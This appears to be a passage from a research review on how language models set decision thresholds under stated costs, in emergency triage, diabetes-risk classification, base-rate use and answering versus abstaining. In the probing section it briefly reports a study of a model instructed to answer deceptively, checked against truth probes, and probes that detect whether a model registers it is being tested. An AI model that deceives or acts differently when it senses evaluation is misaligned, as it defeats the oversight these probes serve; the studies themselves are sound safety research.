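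*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on small open models, also found that the direction of the effect varies. On patient-style versions of the 60 vignettes, free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and lowered it by 10 points in the larger one. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations as they read each case. It identified cases that might need emergency care with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats, but did less well at the point where the model was about to choose a letter. This is consistent with the idea that errors arise when a model turns its assessment into an answer. However, the 60 vignettes appear to include both versions of each scenario, so the classifier had usually trained on a near-copy of the case it was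 judging.

### Good rankings and missed emergencies

Yamin and colleagues, in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, ask whether the misses came from poor medical judgement or from the threshold for sending a patient to hospital. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with reasoning, which means it worked through the problem before answering. The researchers therefore tested GPT-5-mini, along with OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, each at three reasoning settings, for a total of 18 configurations. Each configuration gave a probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department immediately.

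The main analysis uses 576 of the original 960 variants, and 64 of those 576 are emergencies. It omits the 384 for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. On this set, the models' probabilities had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99.

A model that ranks patients this well must have some threshold that catches most emergencies with a modest number of false alarms. Suppose it gives the asthma patient a probability of 0.6 and nearly all the non-emergencies less than 0.3. If it refers only patients above 0.7, it will miss the asthma attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix this more directly than teaching the model more about asthma. If the model instead gave emergencies and sore throats similar probabilities, no threshold would separate them.

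With no costs in the prompt, the three other models that the researchers plotted against GPT-5-mini (GPT-5.4, V4 Pro and Fable 5, all at high reasoning) caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates from 12% to 28%. Whether that is better than ChatGPT Health's record depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A model that caught all 64 emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 28% would avoid ChatGPT Health's 33 misses but raise about 93 more false alarms. It would be the better choice if a miss were more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and most people would accept that ratio for a possible respiratory failure.

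Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals explains much, but not all, of the tool's under-triage. At the tool's false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini could have used its probabilities to find more emergencies than the tool did. They suggest that the tool may not have followed a consistent trade-off between the two errors.

A rough calculation suggests that this gap is large. If the scores for emergencies and for other patients follow bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch about 85% of emergencies. If its threshold were raised until it caught only 48%, it would raise false alarms for fewer than 1% of the other patients. The tool caught 48% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. The real curve won't be this smooth because there were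 so few distinct emergencies, but a high threshold alone would have produced far fewer false alarms than the tool did.

When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral normally increases unnecessary referrals too, so this result suggests that the instruction also made the model's decisions follow its own probabilities more closely.

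The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. OpenAI has not disclosed the tool's system prompt or safeguards, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable stand-in because its decisions matched the tool's published decisions more often than any other model's. But the tool chose among four levels of urgency while GPT-5-mini answered yes or no, and the format experiments show that such a difference can matter a great deal.

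A second analysis uses 1,248 variants and counts a case as an emergency if the physicians considered the emergency department acceptable. This raises the number of emergencies to 640, from 20 scenarios instead of two. (The paper calls all 288 added variants textbook cases, but the original supplement shows that 160 of them concern patients with suicidal thoughts.) AUROCs at high reasoning were lower, at 0.88 to 0.94. The tool performed similarly, catching about 42% of emergencies with 8% false alarms, and was closer to the curve, though still below it. Stating a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. The threshold explanation is therefore more convincing on this larger and more varied set, even though the models ranked its cases less accurately.

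### Defaults when the prompt states no costs

Yamin and colleagues used the logit method described in the previous section to recover each configuration's default cost ratio from its decisions on all 1,248 variants. This step compares a model's decisions only with its own probabilities and doesn't use the physicians' labels. The defaults favoured safety moderately to strongly. They differed between models and between reasoning settings of the same model, so a hospital that changed the reasoning setting to save money could unintentionally change how many patients it sent to the emergency department.

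Every default favoured safety, while ChatGPT Health appeared to favour saving resources, but these findings rest on different measurements. The researchers judged ChatGPT Health by its misses and false alarms against the physicians' labels, and the models by the stated probability at which they began to refer patients. A model that refers anyone to whom it gives a probability above 0.2 is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it gives the asthma patient a probability of only 0.15, it will still miss the attack despite its cautious threshold. A ratio recovered from stated probabilities therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe unless those probabilities are also about right.

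One ratio per configuration described most decisions well. In general, 80% to 100% of decisions matched the rule of referring a patient whenever the model's stated probability exceeded its recovered threshold. These match rates are higher than most of those in the earlier diagnosis study, where models could also defer.

### Decisions under stated costs

The researchers then put seven cost ratios in the prompt, one at a time. One ratio made the two errors equally bad, and the others made a miss or a false alarm 5, 10 or 100 times as bad as the other error. The correct threshold falls from 0.99 when a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss (1:100) to just under 0.01 when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (100:1). For each configuration and ratio, they calculated the ratio implied by the model's decisions and compared it with the one in the prompt.

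GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. These results are much better than those of the diagnosis study, in which GPT-5's ratios sometimes moved the wrong way. The models are newer, but the task was also easier to interpret because the prompt asked what the patient should do and offered no option to defer.

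With reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio stated in the prompt. Their recovered ratios stayed high, so they kept referring patients at low probabilities even when told that unnecessary visits were much worse than misses. A clinic that wanted a cautious system might never notice this failure, because it would appear only when someone tried to reduce referrals or tested the model at a ratio below 1:1.

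The two Claude models moved in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but not far enough: their recovered ratios covered a narrower range than the stated ones, with the largest shortfall at the extremes. This can matter for patients with a small chance of a serious condition. If a model told to use 100:1 acted on 20:1, its threshold would be 0.048 instead of 0.0099, and it would send home a patient it gave a 3% chance of needing emergency care.

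Some of the damping at the extremes may come from the measurement. If a model gives hardly any patients a probability between 1% and 5%, ratios of 20:1 and 100:1 lead to almost the same decisions, and we can't tell from the data which ratio the model is using. The same method and cases didn't produce the same shortfall in GPT and DeepSeek models, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless Claude's probabilities were spread differently. The models may also apply a ratio somewhere between their default and the one in the instruction. If the damping is regular, users could compensate by stating a more extreme ratio than they intend, but they would have to measure the damping first.

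To find out whether the difficulty lay in converting costs into a threshold, the researchers also tried a prompt that stated the threshold. They told the model to judge the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and to answer yes if it was at least 0.09 (for a ratio of 10:1). They tested five thresholds, from 0.09 to 0.91. The results were similar. Models with reasoning generally applied the threshold they were given, while models without reasoning kept using low thresholds that changed little.

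The models that failed probably had trouble forming a probability and comparing it with the threshold, since the arithmetic in the threshold formula was not their main obstacle. The prompt allowed only a yes or a no, so a model without reasoning had no room to write out this step.

The wording of the cost prompt also limits how far the results apply. Yamin and colleagues describe it as ordinary language that a clinical service might use, such as saying that one error is ten times as serious as the other. Their published template is more technical, with a cost for each error, a statement that the model has training in decision analysis and an instruction to minimise the expected cost. Following this instruction shows that a model can apply decision analysis when asked to, but it might respond less precisely to a hospital's request to "err on the side of caution".

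### How much the triage cases can show

The AUROCs on the main set are based on few distinct vignettes. The 576 variants come from four emergency vignettes and 32 others, which form only 128 pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency. If a model gives similar probabilities to all 16 variants of a vignette, an AUROC of 0.95 means that it ranked about six of those pairs wrongly. One more emergency that the model found hard could lower the figure noticeably. Ramaswamy and colleagues resampled whole vignettes so that their confidence intervals would account for the similarity of variants. Yamin and colleagues resampled cases, and if this means individual variants, their intervals are too narrow.

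This problem affects the findings on stated costs less, because they draw on 78 vignettes and don't depend on the physicians' labels. A model that shifts its threshold across 39 scenarios, from a changing mole to a stroke, would probably do so in other scenarios too. But all the cases are short written summaries, and each ends in a decision after one message.

A more basic problem is that the labels record whether physicians thought a patient should go to the emergency department, which is itself a decision. A physician who sends a patient with a 5% chance of a torn aorta to hospital has already judged that a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. The models' probabilities have the same problem, because the models were asked how likely the patient was to need emergency care, not how likely they were to have a particular illness. If a model answers 0.9 because any sensible doctor would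 refer the patient, that answer already accounts for the harm of a miss, and applying a 10:1 ratio counts that harm again. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this double counting in medical models. A cleaner test would ask for the probability of an outcome, such as respiratory failure within two days.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, and those from the weaker models fell within a narrow range. As a result, following a stated ratio exactly does not produce the intended trade-off. Suppose a model told to use 10:1 refers everyone above 0.09, but 30% of the patients to whom it gives 0.09 are emergencies. It will turn away patients with a risk of nearly 30%, which would be right only at a ratio of about 2.3:1. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that local clinicians have reviewed, a method discussed in a later section.

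The calibration results call for some caution because neither test set reflects how often real users have emergencies. Emergencies make up 11% of the main set and 51% of the expanded one, so a model that used a realistic base rate would look badly calibrated on at least one of them. ChatGPT Health's own confidence scores seem a poor substitute. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy within the same vignette.

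*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about respiratory problems, the area in which ChatGPT Health most often underestimated urgency. The test did not state costs, but it gives some idea of how later systems triage. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8%, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%.

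Across each model's 150 responses, the rates of too little urgency were 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3%, and the rates of too much were 5.3%, 6.7% and 7.3%. If the models had differed only in their thresholds, the one with the fewest misses should have raised the most false alarms, but ChatGPT-5.5 had the fewest of both. The differences in false alarms were small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that ChatGPT-5.5 avoided misses simply by sending more people to hospital. Better discrimination is the more natural explanation here, unlike in the comparison between ChatGPT Health and GPT-5-mini.

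## Open-weight models: outputs and internal activations under stated costs

The researchers who tested triage could see only what the models wrote. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers set in training), so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and record each step of its calculations. Liu and colleagues had four such models classify diabetes risk under stated costs. They read the models' answers from next-token probabilities and examined the internal calculations to find out whether a model whose answers don't reflect a cost represents that cost at all.

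### Eleven cost ratios in three phrasings

The patients came from a public dataset of 768 women aged 21 or over, which records whether each woman developed diabetes within five years. Liu and colleagues turned eight facts about each woman, such as her age, blood glucose and body mass index, into a short text. They then prompted each model to classify her risk of developing diabetes with one word, HIGH or LOW. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

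One sentence in the prompt stated the costs. It described either error as 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as bad as the other, or the two as equally bad, which gives 11 ratios. The original phrasing refers to false negatives and false positives, a second phrasing to missing or flagging a patient, and a third to a missed diagnosis and an unnecessary alert.

With no costs in the prompt, the four models flagged 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not. If the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.85. Conventional classifiers reach about 0.83 on the same data. The models therefore ranked patients reasonably well, and their many false alarms came mainly from a low threshold.

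Liu and colleagues measure responses in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of HIGH divided by the probability of LOW. Zero means the two words are equally likely, and a positive value means HIGH is more likely. Merely stating that the two errors were equally costly lowered the log-odds in every model. The median change was −0.25 for Llama 8B, −0.375 for both Qwen models and −1.125 for Llama 70B. A change of −1.125 would lower a 70% probability of HIGH to 43%, changing the label from HIGH to LOW.

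This need not be a mistake. A model that flags half of the women who stay free of diabetes may be weighting misses more heavily than false alarms, and telling it to weight them 1:1 should then make it flag fewer women. But any sentence about errors might have had the same effect, whatever ratio it stated. The researchers did not ask the models for their stated beliefs, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

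### The mirror and coherence tests

The mirror test changes the number in the prompt from 2 to 20 in two opposite cases. When a miss goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the correct threshold falls from 0.333 to 0.048, and HIGH should become more likely. When a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises from 0.667 to 0.952, and HIGH should become less likely. Because the number changes the same way in both cases, the test can detect a model that reacts only to the number. A model passes for a given phrasing if most patients' log-odds move the right way in both cases.

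With the original phrasing, Llama 70B's log-odds of HIGH rose by 0.71 on average when misses became more costly and fell by 0.24 when false alarms did. A rise of 0.71 would take a 40% probability of HIGH to 58%. Qwen 7B's log-odds rose by 0.268 when misses became more costly and by 0.272 when false alarms did, so a larger cost figure made HIGH more likely by almost the same amount whichever error it applied to. A constant bias towards HIGH cannot explain this kind of failure, because it cancels out when the test subtracts one log-odds from another.

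The mirror test uses only two ratios on each side, so a model could pass it while responding erratically to the ratios in between. The coherence test uses all five ratios on each side. Suppose a patient's log-odds are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 as a miss becomes 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 times as costly as a false alarm. Of the ten pairs these values form, eight are in the right order and two are in the wrong one, so the score is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Scores range from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect order. This measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which also adjusts for ties. The researchers calculated a second score for the ratios at which a false alarm is worse, and counted the patients with positive scores on both sides.

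| Model | Phrasing | Change in log-odds as misses go from 2 to 20 times as costly (should be positive) | Change as false alarms go from 2 to 20 times as costly (should be negative) | Patients with positive coherence scores on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Original | +0.71 | −0.24 | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B | Missing a patient | +0.18 | +0.04 | 17.1% |
| Llama 70B | Missed diagnosis | −0.14 | −0.22 | 37.8% |
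| Qwen 32B | Original | +0.46 | −0.67 | 84.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Missing a patient | +0.15 | +0.26 | 9.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Missed diagnosis | −1.45 | +0.08 | 0.1% |
| Llama 8B | Original | +0.07 | +0.12 | 1.2% |
| Llama 8B | Missing a patient | +0.33 | +0.22 | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B | Missed diagnosis | +0.14 | +0.12 | 1.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Original | +0.27 | +0.27 | 6.0% |
| Qwen 7B | Missing a patient | +0.12 | +0.04 | 30.7% |
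| Qwen 7B | Missed diagnosis | −0.42 | −0.51 | 5.6% |

Of the 12 pairs of model and phrasing, only the two larger models with the original phrasing passed both tests. In nine of the other ten, the average response went the same way on both sides. In the tenth, Qwen 32B with the "missed diagnosis" phrasing, both averages went the wrong way, and only two of the 768 patients became more likely to get a HIGH when misses became more costly.

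If a patient's log-odds were in random order, both coherence scores would be positive about 17% of the time. In seven of the ten failing pairs, both were positive less than 10% of the time, so most of these failures are not just noise. A consistent response to the number alone would push the rate below chance, because it orders one side correctly and the other incorrectly. In Llama 70B and Qwen 7B, the direction of that response also depended on the wording. A larger number made HIGH more likely with the "missing a patient" phrasing and less likely with "missed diagnosis".

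The count of two depends partly on which ratios the mirror test compares. When the researchers compared 10 times with 2 times, five of the 12 pairs met the majority rule. Three of the five were Llama 70B with each of its phrasings, although with one phrasing its answers moved the right way for only 51% of patients when false alarms became more costly. The coherence scores show that Llama 70B's answers still became much less orderly when the sentence changed. Qwen 32B failed with both rewordings whichever ratios the researchers compared. Even with the original phrasing, its average log-odds fell by about 0.18 as misses went from 10 to 20 times as costly, although they should have risen.

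Neither test measures whether a model moves its threshold by the right amount, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompt also has the model give a level of risk rather than choose an action, so a model could reasonably give the same label at every ratio, as with the word "likely" in the diagnosis study. But that wouldn't justify changing the label in the wrong direction.

All four models date from 2024 and had to answer immediately with a single word, so they could not work through the costs first. The results are therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models, several of which followed stated cost ratios closely when Yamin and colleagues tested them on triage. The results are more relevant to the small models that organisations run cheaply on large numbers of cases, often with one-word answers.

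### Reading risk and costs from the activations

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers (Llama 70B has 80). At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these lists to predict a property of the prompt. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, high accuracy indicates that the activations contain information about the property. Low accuracy means either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to detect it.

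Liu and colleagues used a simple probe based on the difference between two averages. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for prompts in which misses cost more and (1, 1) for prompts in which false alarms cost more. The averages differ only in the first number, so the probe compares that number with the midpoint, 2. A new prompt with activations of (2.6, 5) is classified as one in which misses cost more, because 2.6 is above 2. Real lists are much longer, but the calculation is the same. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and tested each probe on patients whose data were not used to train it.

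One set of probes predicted which women would develop diabetes. Their AUROCs in each model's best layer were between 0.81 and 0.83, about the same as those of conventional classifiers. The models' answers had similar AUROCs by the rough calculation above, so there is little sign that the activations contained much better risk information than the answers.

Another set of probes predicted which error the prompt described as worse. In Llama 70B, their accuracy was perfect in the first 30 layers and then dropped by nearly 20%. At about the same depth, the probes for diabetes risk and for the model's own answer were most accurate. The other models showed similar patterns, with the drop at different layers. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the model combining the costs with the patient's details at that point. But the probes' accuracy would also drop if the model stopped carrying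 the cost information forward.

The researchers also applied the mirror test to the activations. They estimated the direction in which the activations moved when the stated cost rose from 2 to 20, first for misses and then for false alarms. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 70B, the directions were nearly identical in the first 30 layers, and their similarity was still about 0.8 in later ones. The shared component made up 68% to 94% of the response to the size of the cost. A probe trained to detect a larger cost for one error also detected it for the other, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 1.00. The probe's ranking should have reversed if the activations had represented the two costs as pushing the decision in opposite directions.

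Some of this similarity is to be expected, because both prompts contain the number 20, and a model may represent the number separately from the error it describes. Llama 70B also passed both tests of its answers with the original phrasing. The small part of its internal response that differed between the two errors was apparently enough to move its answers in opposite directions. A shared direction in the activations is therefore weak evidence that a model will apply costs incorrectly, and the model's answers are better evidence.

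### Why readable information may go unused

A probe is separate from the model it examines and may detect information that the model never uses. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as one of the method's main limitations. For example, after the model has finished reading the sentence, its activations might still record which error the prompt named first, even if no later step uses that information.

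To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT, an earlier language model. They found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT needed that property to predict words.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on Google's Gemma-2-9B, instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of components, then compared those that mattered most to a truth probe with those that most affected the model's answers. Only about 12% of the top components were the same. Removing shared components changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and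 removing random ones changed 1%. Some components the probe used did influence the answers, but the probe's accuracy alone could not have shown which ones.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the larger models used the cost direction. They compared a model's activations for each patient at 20:1 and 1:20, and measured how far the activations moved along the direction typical of the other patients. In the larger models, patients with larger movements also tended to have larger changes in the model's answers, with correlations of up to 0.73 in Qwen 32B and 0.66 in Llama 70B. In the smaller models, the correlation was moderately negative. This matches the behavioural results, since only the larger models passed with the original phrasing. However, some third property of the patients' records could produce both changes. Liu and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the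 answers changed. Other researchers have used that approach to move a model's criterion, as a later section describes.

The perfect score in the early layers is weaker evidence than it looks. The two kinds of prompt use the same vocabulary but differ in which error the multiplier describes, and therefore in word order. A probe can separate them perfectly from activations that record only this difference in wording and not what the costs mean for the decision. Liu and colleagues attribute the early score to wording, and put more weight on the layers where both risk and cost direction remain readable as the model forms its answer.

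*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. Probes identified with 100% accuracy whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the information about format and source. This drop was almost inevitable, because each type of problem came from a different dataset and the source therefore identified the type exactly. Such a design cannot show whether the probes detected the type of reasoning or only the format and source, though it does not rule out that the model also represents the type of reasoning. The cost prompts have the same weakness, because their wording identifies the cost direction exactly.

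Researchers can check whether the wording of a question gives away its answer by training a classifier on the text alone. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, a classifier given only the words of the questions had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. For the cost prompts, the classifier would also need word order as input, since both kinds of prompt contain the same words.

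Another useful check would be to train the probe on one phrasing and test it on another, since it may not work equally well on both. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes that also use the difference between two averages, but to detect whether a model registers that a prompt is a test. Two directions built from the same wording and different examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. With different wordings, the similarity averaged 0.37.

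### How far a stated base rate moves the answer

A prompt can also state the base rate, which should move the decision just as the costs do. In log-odds, a classifier should flag a case when

log-odds of a true case + ln(cost ratio) ≥ 0,

and a change in the base rate adds a fixed amount to the first term.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured how far a stated base rate moves the answers of six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion weights. He tested each as a base model, trained only to predict text, and again after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. The models had to decide whether a human or an AI had written a German text, and the prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI. Raising this share from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, so the log-odds that a text came from AI should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for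 every text.

| Model | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 (6% of 2.77) | 10.65 (384%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 (18%) | 10.93 (394%) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 (15%) | 6.25 (226%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 (36%) | 5.39 (194%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 (51%) | 3.67 (132%) |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.17 (42%) | 1.21 (44%) |

Suppose a model gives a text a 20% probability of being written by an AI when the stated share of AI texts is 20%. If the stated share is 80% instead, the probability should rise to 80%. With the average shifts for Gemma 3 4B, the base model would give 23% and the post-trained model more than 99.9%. The base models responded too little, and five of the six post-trained models responded too much. The base models shifted by nearly the same amount for every text, as they should, while the shift in the post-trained models varied considerably between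 texts. Laubrock speculates that post-trained models treat the sentence stating the share less as prior information and more as a hint about the expected answer. A similar tendency might explain why some models in the diabetes study reacted to a larger number regardless of which error it described.

The size of the overreaction depends on the wording. When the sentence gave the human share first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61, still about twice the correct amount. Post-trained models also give more extreme log-odds in general, so their contrast with base models is much smaller than in the table when shifts are measured against the normal spread between texts. On that scale, the stated base rate moved base models by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. The benchmark of 2.77 also assumes that the probabilities of the two answer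 words express the model's belief about the text. This is doubtful for base models that often put much of their probability on other words.

The same kind of benchmark can be used to roughly gauge the size of the cost responses. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 multiplies the cost ratio by 10, which should add ln 10, or 2.30, to the log-odds if the answer words reflect belief and costs in this simple way. In the two pairs that passed both tests, the average shifts were in the correct direction and ranged from 0.24 to 0.71, or 11% to 31% of that amount. These models had also been post-trained, so post-training evidently does not make models overreact to every number in a prompt. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and a correct answer does not require log-odds of any particular size.

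The stated base rate mainly moved the criterion, as it should. Laubrock made 72 comparisons across models, texts and the order of the two answer options. In 48, a higher stated share of AI texts moved the criterion towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share was stated. Discrimination (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

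The models' answers discriminated poorly to begin with, however. They were often near or below chance, even though probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the type of text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) attributes many such gaps to a badly placed threshold. A small Qwen model in that study answered that all 1,200 conclusions it was shown followed from their premises, although half were invalid. Its token probabilities still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Laubrock points out that a badly placed threshold can't explain discrimination below chance, because it can make every answer the same but can't make a model rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

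Unlike Liu and colleagues, Laubrock also intervened in the models' calculations, swapping activations in OLMo 2 and Apertus between the base model and a version that had been through the first stage of post-training. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the text had almost no effect on how well the answers separated human from AI texts. Swapping them at the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred most or all of the difference between the two versions. In these layers, post-training had changed how the model used its representation of the text much more than the representation itself. This sometimes helped. When Apertus judged whether negated statements were true, post-training raised the d′ of its answers from −0.88 to the maximum the test could measure, although probes could read the truth perfectly in both versions. Laubrock did not use these swaps to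 study the overreaction to the base rate, so its source remains unknown.

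## Experiments that penalise wrong answers and allow abstention

The models discussed so far judged things such as a patient's illness or the author of a text. A model makes a similar decision about its own knowledge when it is asked a factual question and must either answer or say that it doesn't know. A wrong answer may mislead the user, while abstaining only gives up the chance of being right. Researchers study this decision by stating a scoring rule in the prompt, and most of their results are worse than those from triage.

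### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If c is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × L. This is zero or more when

c ≥ L / (1 + L).

With L at 10, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.909. A model that is 85% sure of its answer should abstain, because answering would lose 0.65 points on average. At 95% it should answer, for an average gain of 0.45.

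This is the threshold formula for classification, with a correct answer as the "true case" and answering in place of flagging. A wrong answer is a false positive and loses L points. Abstaining when the answer would have been right is a false negative and loses the 1 point it would have earned. A penalty of 10 therefore gives a cost ratio of 1:10 and the same threshold as for the forum that closes accounts at once.

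Some researchers reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining t, the model should answer when c is above t. A reward of 0.75 leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 3, and a reward of 0.9 to the same decisions as a penalty of 9.

### Separate queries for the answer, the confidence and the decision

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from medical licensing exams, a test of 57 school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The prompt included the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal.

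In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so no policy could score higher than refusing every question. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. The researchers then replaced the questions with gambles that had four options and the same scoring. The models refused 93% to 99% of these, so they could apply the scoring rule when they had no question to answer. Overconfidence may explain part of the difference, since a model that was certain of its answer would expect no loss from giving it. But GPT-4o's scores imply that it got only about 52% of the GPQA questions right when it could not refuse.

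The models also refused when they should have guessed. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold for answering is an 11% chance of being right. A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so even guessing scores better on average than refusing.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, prompt chaining, splits the task into three queries. In the first, the model answers the question. In the second, it is shown its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. In the third, it is given this probability and the scoring rule, and chooses whether to answer or refuse. The table gives average scores for the six models, where 1 means answering everything correctly and 0 means refusing everything.

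| Questions | Points for right and wrong answers | No scoring rule | Scoring rule in a single prompt | Prompt chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | +1, −8 | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| 57 subjects | +1, −8 | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| GPQA | +1, −8 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| Medical exams | +8, −1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 57 subjects | +8, −1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | +8, −1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

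Stating the scoring rule in a single prompt made little difference. Chaining greatly reduced the losses when the penalty for errors was large, although on two of the three sets the models would still have scored higher by refusing every question. When the penalty was small, chaining lowered the scores slightly because the models refused some questions that were worth a guess. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse when the penalty is small.

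Putting the same three steps into one prompt did not help consistently. With separate queries, the models calculated the expected score much more often. In one reply without this calculation, a model was 95% sure of its answer but refused to give it because a mistake would lose 8 points, even though the expected score for answering was 0.55 points. Using separate queries also tended to make the answers more accurate and the confidence estimates better calibrated, so the gain did not come only from better reasoning about expected scores.

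Chaining also helped two reasoning models from early 2025. With a penalty of 8 on GPQA, it raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. These models are now old, but their scores show that the ability to reason at length did not by itself solve the problem.

### RiskEval: penalties from 0.1 to 100

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most from 2025, with a procedure they call RiskEval. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model either answered or abstained, and also reported its confidence. The questions came from a school mathematics test, the hardest part of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult questions from experts in many fields.

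As the penalty rises from 1 to 100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence stayed almost flat. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made little difference.

The researchers then decided whether each model should answer or abstain by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold L/(1 + L). The table shows results for six of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + L to make different penalties comparable, and abstaining from everything again scores 0. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within bands of similar confidence.

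| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Decisions that matched the formula | Score from the model's decisions | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
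| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 0.82 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

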